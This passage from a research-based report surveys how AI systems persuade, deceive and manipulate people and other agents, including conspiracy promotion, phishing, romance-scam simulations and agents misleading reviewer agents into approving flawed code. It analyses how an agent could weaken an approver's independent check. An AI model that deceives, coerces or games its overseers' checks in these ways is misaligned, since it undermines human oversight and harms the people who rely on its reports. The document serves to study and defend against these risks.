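People also update less reliably than the receivers in these models. Evidence moves an ideal reasoner towards the truth on average. But in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when language models argued for or against conspiracy theories. The theoretical models also leave out some kinds of influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow don't allow the sender to affect the receiver's payoffs, which excludes bribes and threats. Their receiver's preferences never change, so the theory doesn't describe an agent that makes an engineer care less about safety. It is of little help in understanding an agent that is simply mistaken, as Meta's was.

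So neither theorem supports the claim that a superintelligence could talk its way out of a box. A gatekeeper who has resolved to refuse whatever happens is like an approver who demands more than 100% certainty, which no test can provide. If gatekeepers were ideal reasoners with fixed preferences and really had such a standard, an Oracle AI could never persuade them to release it, however intelligent it was. But the claim is about humans, and the games suggest that some people who think they have such a standard don't.

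The theorem about tests raises a more ordinary worry. The approver who lets in 30 unsafe changes hasn't made a mistake, whereas a gatekeeper who opens the box presumably has. Training approvers to resist manipulation therefore wouldn't stop those changes.

### What independent evidence changes

The approver needs information that the agent didn't choose. Suppose the approver has a separate check that never flags a safe change and catches 80% of the unsafe ones. If the agent keeps its old test, the check catches 24 of the 30 unsafe changes that passed, and the approver is right 94% of the time.

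But an agent that knows about the check will adapt. A change that passes the check is already about 68% likely to be safe, so the agent no longer needs its own test to raise that likelihood to 50%. Its best choice is now a test that every change passes, which gives the approver no information. The approver accepts the 30 safe changes and the 14 unsafe ones that the check missed, and is right 86% of the time. The agent can't push an ideal approver below 86%, because the approver could always ignore the agent and rely on the check.

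A weaker check may not help. If it caught only half of the unsafe changes, the agent could choose a test that passed 60 of the 70. The check would stop 30 of those, the other 30 would get through, and the approver would be right 70% of the time, as before. The same thing happens with any check that catches less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the unsafe changes, because the agent loosens its test until the check no longer helps.

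The check's value depends on its catch rate for the changes this agent proposes. A company might measure a catch rate of 80% on ordinary bugs, then run the check with the same model that wrote the changes. If that model misses the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it, the real rate could well be below 57%. The approver would then gain nothing from the check while believing that it caught 80% of unsafe changes.

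## Can AI systems change people's minds in conversation?

In the previous section's models, the listener reasons perfectly. To find out how far an AI can persuade ordinary people, researchers pay them to argue with a chatbot, usually about politics, and measure whether their opinions change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is probably the largest study of this kind. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, worked on it with several universities, and *Science* published it in December 2025.

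### How such an experiment works

A participant first rates how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, a language model is instructed to argue for a stance the researchers chose in advance. The participant and the model exchange messages for two to ten rounds, and the participant then rates the statement again. Nobody tries to persuade the control group. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so if the treatment group averages 60 and the control group 50, the effect is ten percentage points.

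The control group is needed because people may change their answers just from being asked twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the gap between them must come from the conversation or from chance.

Across all the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the stance. Participants could have left with their fee after two rounds, but they stayed for seven on average. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, or roughly ten points compared with seven.

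Much of what a message-only agent writes is closer to the 200-word message than to a conversation, since a busy colleague may read an email and never reply. That reduces the agent's influence but far from eliminates it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues also found, in *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, that single messages shifted attitudes among 4,829 participants, even on polarised questions such as a ban on assault weapons.

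### What makes a model persuasive

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, can matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. The persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models they tested. It raised a version of Llama small enough for a laptop from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o. Training models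 to imitate the most successful conversations made no significant difference.

Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions their demographic details, to personalise its arguments added only 0.4 points on average. Instructing it to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points more than telling it to "Be as persuasive as you can", and also worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to moral values.

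These results all arise because models persuade by making many factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. But models that make more claims also get more of them wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt reached an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

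The errors seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. So a developer could probably reduce the errors without losing much persuasiveness, although nobody in these experiments had a reason to try.

Both of the methods that worked here could also make a coding agent persuasive. It can produce facts about the repository faster than anyone can check them, and its developer may have trained it on whether people accept its proposals. That training rewards good changes, but, much as the reward model did, it also rewards descriptions that make a change look good, even if the developer doesn't intend it to.

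### Arguing for something false

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, uses arguments, information or framing without lies or threats, while deception works by causing a false belief. Costello and colleagues tested both in their work on conspiracy theories and found no consistent advantage for the truth. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for the theory or against it. The researchers measured the effects by comparing each person's belief before and after. They did not include a control group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier studies of this design had found almost no change in one.

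In the first experiment, a GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them. The standard GPT-4o had about the same effects in both directions, and it complied with 97% of the instructions to promote a theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

With a one-line instruction to use only accurate arguments, the model raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But a model can still mislead by selecting true statements and leaving out their context. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about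 11 points.

Newer models varied widely when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points. How easily an AI can mislead people therefore depends heavily on what its developer has trained it to refuse.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, another copy of the model rebutted the false claims, and belief in the conspiracy theories fell to about six points below its starting level. A company whose agent has misled someone may therefore be able to correct the false belief, but only if it learns what happened. Participants gave few signs that they would have realized on their own that they had been misled. They rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than the one that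 debunked them, and its arguments as stronger.

Choosing participants who felt unsure probably inflated these effects, because such people are easier to persuade than committed believers or sceptics. But an approver looking at an unfamiliar change is normally unsure too.

### Against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. The experiments on attitudes covered ten British policy issues and included a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. In most groups, the best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

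| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
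| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another eight hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool showed the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The AI also persuaded 48% of the people who had opposed its stance, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

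The AI's advantage seems to be mostly speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing a message-only agent, because length and speed are easy to limit. It may not fully apply to email, where a person can spend an afternoon on one message.

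Participants were bad at noticing errors. Those whose persuader made a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. An approver's feeling that something is wrong would therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent's claims are accurate.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not make them harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. This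 fits what happened at Meta, where a label on the agent's post didn't stop an employee from following it. The questions in the experiments were trivial, however, and people may argue harder about something that matters to them.

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) synthesizes two years of the institute's research, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The research behind that conclusion includes the experiments just described, so the synthesis shouldn't count as separate confirmation of them.

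### One conversation and a million

These effects fade. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their 2026 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

An average shift of ten points is a poor guide to how far one person will move, because people differ so much. When GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory, participants moved by about 12 points on average, but 16% of them moved by at least 40. The effect of a shift also depends on where the person started. With the 50% threshold from the previous section, a ten-point push changes the decision of an approver who began at 45%, but not of one who began at 20%. Whether the shift later fades hardly matters here,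 since the approver may click the button a minute after reading the message.

Suppose a million people discuss a policy with an AI, and 400,000 of them oppose it at the start. In the 2026 experiments, the share of opponents who were converted was 16.5 percentage points higher with the AI than with human persuaders, which would mean 66,000 more converts here. If conversions fade at the same rate as the shift in average ratings, about 18,000 of those extra converts would remain months later, enough to decide a close vote. This comparison favors the human persuaders because it assumes they would otherwise hold the same million conversations. At 14 minutes each, those conversations would occupy about 117 people full time for a year, so in practice most of them would never take place without an AI.

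### The objection from attention

To persuade a million people in conversation, an AI system would first have to get them to talk to it. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is the "easy" part. Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is harder, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Participants in the experiments were paid to take part, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention.

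Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, so most of that money presumably goes on reaching people, and the saving is much smaller than the low cost of the arguments would suggest.

Others are unimpressed by AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to these models, and sees no evidence of them working in practice. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI's lead probably doesn't extend outside the lab, but adds that we understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. The lack of evidence is a fairly weak argument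 against real-world effects, because successful persuasion may leave no trace except people who think they made up their own minds. Still, an effect large enough to transform elections should be hard to miss, and Simon seems right about mass persuasion for now.

Each of the obstacles that Simon describes is lower for the agent in the running example. The engineer reads its messages because that is part of the job. Rival political campaigns answer each other, but often nobody at the company is arguing that the billing code is fine. The engineer probably had no opinion about the fault before the message arrived, so the agent doesn't have to change a settled view. The company lowered these obstacles on purpose when it gave the agent a channel to its staff.

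One experiment comes close to this situation. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out causes from data) to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the specialists had two defensible ways to proceed. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists didn't know about the coin flip.

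Participants went with the agent's choice, which had been decided by a coin flip, 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Asked to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A company's records of these decisions would have shown a human expert's reasoning, with no sign of the coin flip.

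Both options in this trial were defensible, and deferring to the agent was a reasonable way to save time, so the trial doesn't show that experts will accept bad advice. It also doesn't establish that they changed their beliefs, since some may have gone along without being persuaded. Engineers can also run the code, which is a better check than anyone has on an opinion about tax. But many software decisions, such as whether a risk is worth taking before a deadline, are judgement calls that no test can settle. An agent that consistently favoured one side in those decisions could greatly change what a company does without lying.

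Attention is limited at work too. An engineer with forty unread messages won't spend 14 minutes debating one of them, and colleagues will start to skim messages from an agent that writes too often. Simon's objection therefore still applies to an agent that sends too many messages, but much less to one whose messages are usually worth reading.

### Manipulation as a risk to measure

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the dangers they formally track. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, originally tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, preferring to address it through rules on how people use its products, such as limits on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold for this risk covers models that someone could misuse to substantially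 change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also takes the second approach. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four named risks: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

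What to measure is less settled. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and Brown (2024) criticized unclear definitions of AI persuasion and the focus of existing safeguards on its outcomes. An effect in percentage points is one such outcome. It doesn't show whether a model persuaded people with good evidence or invented evidence, so an evaluator also has to check the model's claims, as both Hackenburg studies did.

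The EU code addresses manipulation aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. An engineer approving a change to the billing code isn't a large population and probably wouldn't count as a high-stakes decision-maker. A model could therefore pass an assessment built around voters and still be very good at persuading engineers to approve its pull requests. To find out, a company would have to test its own approvers, ideally with some proposals it already knows are bad.

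## Can AI systems get people to act?

An agent that can only send messages needs somebody to click, approve, pay or sign for it, and people often change their minds without changing what they do. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots moved voters towards the opposing candidate but seldom changed how they planned to vote. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump on average after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one.

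Other researchers have therefore measured people's choices and actions. In all the experiments below, the researchers gave the model its goal, much as a criminal or an unscrupulous company might. The results are evidence of how well models can get people to act, but not of how often a model would try to on its own initiative.

### Steering people towards a bad choice

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 participants. Some made financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

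The assistant was GPT-4o with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral version tried to help the participant. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of making the participant prefer a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

Participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one in the financial scenarios, and in 42.3% and 12.8% of cases in the emotional scenarios. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the financial scenarios, a gap of about 26 points instead of 33.) The list of strategies made almost no difference to these rates, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants who talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared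 with 13% for the version with only a hidden goal. Large majorities found both versions helpful.

The decisions in this trial were hypothetical, so a participant who chose badly lost nothing and had little reason to be careful. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, paid participants according to how they invested. Each one chose between two providers of a fund that tracked the same index. A provider took a fixed fee, β, from each payment of x into the fund, and a share, α, of the final value. What the investor ended up with was therefore proportional to

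(x − β)(1 − α)

and the rest of the formula depended only on the market, which was the same for both. Suppose that one provider charges 1 per payment and 4% at the end, while the other charges 4 per payment and 1% at the end. Someone who pays in 200 each time keeps the equivalent of 191.04 per payment with the first provider and 194.04 with the second, whatever the market does. At 50 per payment, the first provider is better. There is always a right answer, and anyone with a calculator and the formula could find it, but it isn't obvious from looking at the fees.

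Compared with no advice, a chatbot that promoted the better provider raised the share of people who chose that provider by 23.6 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse provider lowered that share by 29.3 points. The researchers also told some participants that the chatbot came from their bank, and that the bank had a financial interest in their decision. These participants followed the chatbot about as much as the others did, whereas in the cheap-talk model, listeners allow for a bias they know about.

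Human advisers who earned a commission for promoting a provider also influenced people, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot moved another 9.9% of investors to the better provider than they did when promoting that one, and another 13.6% to the worse provider when promoting that one. Professional financial advisers did better than lay advisers but didn't match the chatbot.

This closely resembles code review. An approver could often find out whether a change is safe, but doing so takes effort, and a fluent explanation is already on the screen. *The Illusion of Choice* reports an even larger effect in a synthetic task, where people's decisions became less accurate by up to 50 percentage points when an AI assistant reframed the evidence. However, 50 points was the largest drop, and someone had corrupted both the assistant's sources and its instructions.

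### From a conversation to an action

In the largest trial of behaviour, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly from Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements with the model, which argued for one side. A control group instead read cards that also argued for one side, much like a biased leaflet. Participants could then take two actions on the topic, one free and one that used some of their bonus money.

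| Topic | Free action | Action with the participant's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Signing a petition: more people did it after talking to the AI | Donating to a campaign group: no detectable difference |
| Finance | Asking to consult a financial adviser: no detectable difference | Investing in the chosen strategy: more people did it after talking to the AI |
| Health | Asking to consult a health adviser: no detectable difference | Paying for a trial of the supplement: no detectable difference |

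The AI shifted beliefs on all three topics, at least under some instructions, but it changed only two of the six actions. Policy was the only topic where it had more effect on free actions than on the others. In finance, people were more willing to stake money on a strategy they had just discussed, but no more willing to talk to an adviser about it. Perhaps the AI had answered their questions, so an adviser seemed unnecessary. People's willingness to act may depend on whether a request follows naturally from the conversation, as well as on what it costs.

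The researchers gave the model two sets of instructions. The first told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt and fear. The second gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique under the first set and 8.8% under the second. Yet both sets had about the same effect on people's behaviour, and people's beliefs changed less in conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt. A company that filters an agent's messages for emotional pressure might therefore remove something objectionable without making the agent much less influential.

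The 8.8% result is also the closest any of these trials comes to a model acting on its own initiative, because the model sometimes turned to manipulation when nobody had suggested it. But the researchers supplied the goal, which is very different from a model choosing its own goal and then looking for people to carry it out.

These results may not apply to other settings. Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the sums at stake were small everywhere. Nobody has run the same experiment on engineers with permission to deploy code.

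### Phishing

Phishing means sending a message that poses as legitimate to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing targets a particular person, using facts about them. It is a good test of whether an AI that can only write can get people to act, since the attacker succeeds only if the recipient does something.

In the best-known early study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 volunteers, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups, sent each group a different kind of email, and tracked who clicked a link. In the group that received ordinary spam, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails that the AI produced with human help.

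The AI needed more information than the experts to do equally well. It searched for each recipient online and wrote to them about their own work, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. However, an AI can research a thousand people more cheaply than an expert can, which is why the researchers estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could easily be anywhere from a third to nearly three quarters. The volunteers had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more willing to click.

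A later trial found a much lower rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked a link. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about 4.5% of the emails succeeded. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison. The emails came from templates instead of research on each person, and getting several within a few days may have put the volunteers on their guard, so the lower rate doesn't mean that models had become worse at phishing.

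Click rates vary widely even without AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier field experiments, including one in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. Because the choice of message can nearly triple the click rate, no single number describes how well AI phishing works. Serious ethical concerns also limit what researchers can measure, so *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious AI-written emails looked instead of sending the emails to their intended targets.

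Even a 4.5% click rate is enough for a criminal, since emailing 16 independent recipients would more likely than not produce at least one click. A company's own agent doesn't need to pose as a trusted sender because it already is one, so its colleagues may comply far more often than a phisher's targets do. But the agent also has a reputation to lose, since an engineer who catches it in a lie can tell the whole team, whereas a phisher who is caught can start again from a new address.

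### Scams that build trust first

Some requests require building trust first. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text before steering the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, a human and an AI agent, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

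Participants complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human partners'. That is about ten people compared with four, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the humans recommended a puzzle app. The human partners worked at a university and had six hours of training, so professional scammers would probably have done better. Still, participants reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70–80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

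Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In the operation the researchers mapped in most detail, 87% of staff did the early work of finding people and gaining their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Nobody reported an AI running a whole scam, and insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

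These are criminals using a model as a tool. People choose the victims, send most of the messages and collect the money. In every account, senior staff took over the last stage, when the victim pays, because the operation considered a mistake then too costly. So the most experienced criminals don't yet trust AI with the hardest request, although that may be as much from habit as from testing what the AI could do.

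Simulations can't settle whether AI systems can get people to act. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) presents an agent that conducts scam conversations, but it was tested on simulated users, so the results don't show how many real people would comply.

### Why small requests matter most

People in these trials were most readily persuaded to click a link, which takes a second and usually does no harm. People asked to hand over their savings have a lot to lose and good reason to stop and think. This caution depends on what they themselves stand to lose, which inside an organisation can be far less than what everyone else stands to lose. An engineer who merges a bad change may lose an afternoon, while thousands of customers pay the wrong amount. A finance employee who pays a false invoice spends the company's money.

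Suppose an engineer believes that one in 200 of an agent's proposals is harmful, and that a careful ten-minute check would always find the problem. If a harmful change takes the engineer two hours to clean up, each check saves them 120/200 minutes on average, or 36 seconds. An engineer who thought only of their own time would never check. But if the change creates 100 hours of work for the company, each check saves the company 30 minutes, three times as long as the check takes. The engineer therefore has an incentive to skip checks that would benefit the company, even without being careless or gullible.

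An engineer who approves everything in this example is right 99.5% of the time, so they will come to see checking as a waste of effort. This may be part of why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. When people approve routine requests by default, an agent hardly needs to be persuasive to get a harmful request approved. The request only has to look like the others, and a mistaken agent will make it look that way without intending to.

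High-stakes requests still matter, but they attract attention. If the agent in the running example asked an engineer for a password or asked finance to move half the company's cash, someone would probably ask why. People seldom question a request to open a file, approve a small change or forward a report. Many of these small acts are reversible, which is a safeguard if somebody notices the problem in time. An engineer can undo a merge within minutes, for example, but nobody can recall a confidential file once an outsider has it.

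Employees also follow apparent authority. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* summarises a 2018 study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson, who analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public body. Signs of urgency made employees more likely to click, and signs of authority had a stronger effect. An agent that management has introduced and that writes from a company account starts with some authority, even if it doesn't deserve any.

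### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People sometimes act for an AI that hasn't asked them to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some missed the way it wrote or had built their work around it, while others described losing a friend or partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, users again campaigned with petitions and posts, but OpenAI went ahead.

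OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Apparently, a model can have enough devoted users to put public pressure on its developer even when most users are indifferent to it. The campaign lasted much longer than most of the effects on opinions described in the previous section, perhaps because the users kept talking to the model.

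Nothing in the episode suggests that GPT-4o planned the campaign. The users had their own reasons to campaign and organised themselves. Training is a simpler explanation for their attachment. Developers train models partly on what users like, and in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Rewarding a model for pleasing people can make some of them fond of it, even if the model has no aim of surviving. This case is very different from that of the agent that tried to pressure an open-source maintainer in 2026.

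We also can't tell how much of the campaign was due to attachment, because there was no control group and customers complain when a company withdraws any popular product. But the participant in the WhatsApp trial who found the AI almost addictive had used it for only a week, so strong feelings can evidently form quickly.

A company could have trouble restricting its own agent even if the agent never intended to influence anyone. Engineers who had worked with the agent for a year, and found it pleasant and usually right, might argue against taking away its access or replacing it. They might be correct, but management would also ask them whether the agent was safe, and unlike ChatGPT's users, some of them could change its permissions themselves.

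## Can one AI agent get another to act for it?

Suppose the company in the running example shifts the job of deploying routine fixes from engineers to a second AI agent, which reads requests and deploys the code it judges to be ready. The message-only agent still can't deploy anything itself, but it can now send a request to an agent that can deploy code within seconds, without any person having to read the request first.

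The deployment agent might consider a message and reach the wrong conclusion. It might also fall for a prompt injection and follow the message as though its owner had written it. Researchers have tested agents' judgement by having other agents persuade, deceive or threaten them.

### Five settings

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one agent can change another's decisions. In three of its five simulated settings, an agent asks a reviewer agent to approve something the reviewer should reject.

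The first is a privacy review at an invented consulting firm. An operations agent proposes new features, and a compliance agent checks them against a long policy based on European data protection law. One feature would score employees on their Slack messages for use in performance reviews, without the assessment the law requires. In the code review, an agent submits software with a hidden flaw, such as a rounding error that made 25 of 10,000 sampled invoices wrong by a cent. The reviewer can read the code and run tests, including a security test that the author can't see and the flawed code fails. In the methods review, an agent submits a draft report on impulsivity in dogs that leaves out an analysis the study's published plan required, yet states that the study followed the plan throughout.

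The other two settings require no approval. In the first, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. In the second, two research agents work on separate ideas and read each other's posts on a shared forum.

In the privacy and code reviews, the agent seeking approval could normally only look up the policy and write to the reviewer, so it was a message-only agent facing an AI approver. Six models played this role and three played the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, and the other two reviewers were different models or smaller relatives of the six. The first four settings produced more than 52,000 usable conversations.

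### Two ways to measure the effect

In the baseline runs, the researchers told the agent to present its request without arguing for it and to accept the reviewer's decision. Reviewers approved about 8% of the flawed requests. In the treated runs, the researchers told the agent to do whatever it took to win approval, using persuasion, deception or coercion. Coercion means changing someone's behavior by threatening or imposing penalties, so for those runs they added tools for actions such as filing a complaint about the reviewer.

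Models don't always follow instructions, so Smith and colleagues report two estimates. The first compares baseline runs with runs in which the agent attempted the assigned kind of influence and followed the other rules. The second compares baseline runs with all runs in which the researchers gave the instruction, including those in which the agent refused. The first estimate would matter more to a company worried about a determined agent, and the second to a company worried about what happens when somebody gives its agent a bad instruction.

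| Rise in approval, in percentage points | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an actual attempt, three reviews pooled | 17.7 | 35.5 | 15.0 |
| After the instruction, three reviews pooled | 18.9 | 31.2 | 5.7 |
| After the instruction, privacy review | 16.2 | 37.0 | −0.6 |
| After the instruction, code review | 27.2 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| After the instruction, methods review | 10.4 | 13.8 | 8.5 |

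(The pooled rows use samples of equal size and the others use every run, which changes the results by a few tenths of a point.)

A second approver protects much less against an agent that lies than against one that makes an honest mistake. If two independent reviewers each approve 8% of flawed requests, both approve about 0.6% of them. If deception raises each reviewer's rate to 39%, both approve about 15%, more than twenty times as many.

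The code review result is also troubling because persuasion worked better there than in the other two reviews, even though the reviewer could run a test that exposed the flaw. An approver with evidence not selected by the agent should be hard to mislead, but this reviewer still had to decide how serious a problem was, and the agent could argue about that. An independent test protects a company only if the approver runs it and treats the result as decisive.

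### Lies, honest arguments and threats

The researchers forbade the persuading agents to invent facts, but 57% of these agents' conversations with reviewers contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. Some of these claims were probably honest errors. The estimate for actual attempts excludes conversations with false claims and still shows a rise of 17.7 points, so models seem able to get flawed work approved without saying anything false. But telling an agent to be persuasive evidently makes it less accurate, as Smith and colleagues found in this study and Hackenburg and colleagues found when models argued with people.

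Asking the agent afterwards whether it lied would not be a reliable check. In the deception runs, agents acknowledged between 18% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of their false claims. Sonnet's figure may be low partly because it didn't recognise some of its claims as false.

Threats had less effect. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the pressure 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time. When they approved a request, they never gave a threat as the reason. The agents making the threats nearly always argued their case as well, so the arguments may have won those approvals. But a reviewer that gave in to pressure might also prefer to cite an argument.

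The gap between 15.0 and 5.7 points for coercion is largely due to some models refusing to take part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. The 15.0 figure may also be too high, because it is based on the one-fifth of runs that met all the conditions, and these may differ from the rest in other ways.

To avoid this problem, the researchers also divided the instruction's effect on approval by the rise in attempts it caused. Across all coercion runs, the instruction raised approval by 5.9 points and the share of runs with a threat by 61.6 points, which gives about 9.5 points per attempt. The equivalent figures are 41.7 points for deception and 20.4 for persuasion. This calculation assumes that the instruction affects approval only through attempts, which isn't quite true because approval also rose somewhat in runs without an attempt. Adjusting for this lowers the estimates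 to about 36 points for deception and about 6 for coercion, and leaves persuasion unchanged.

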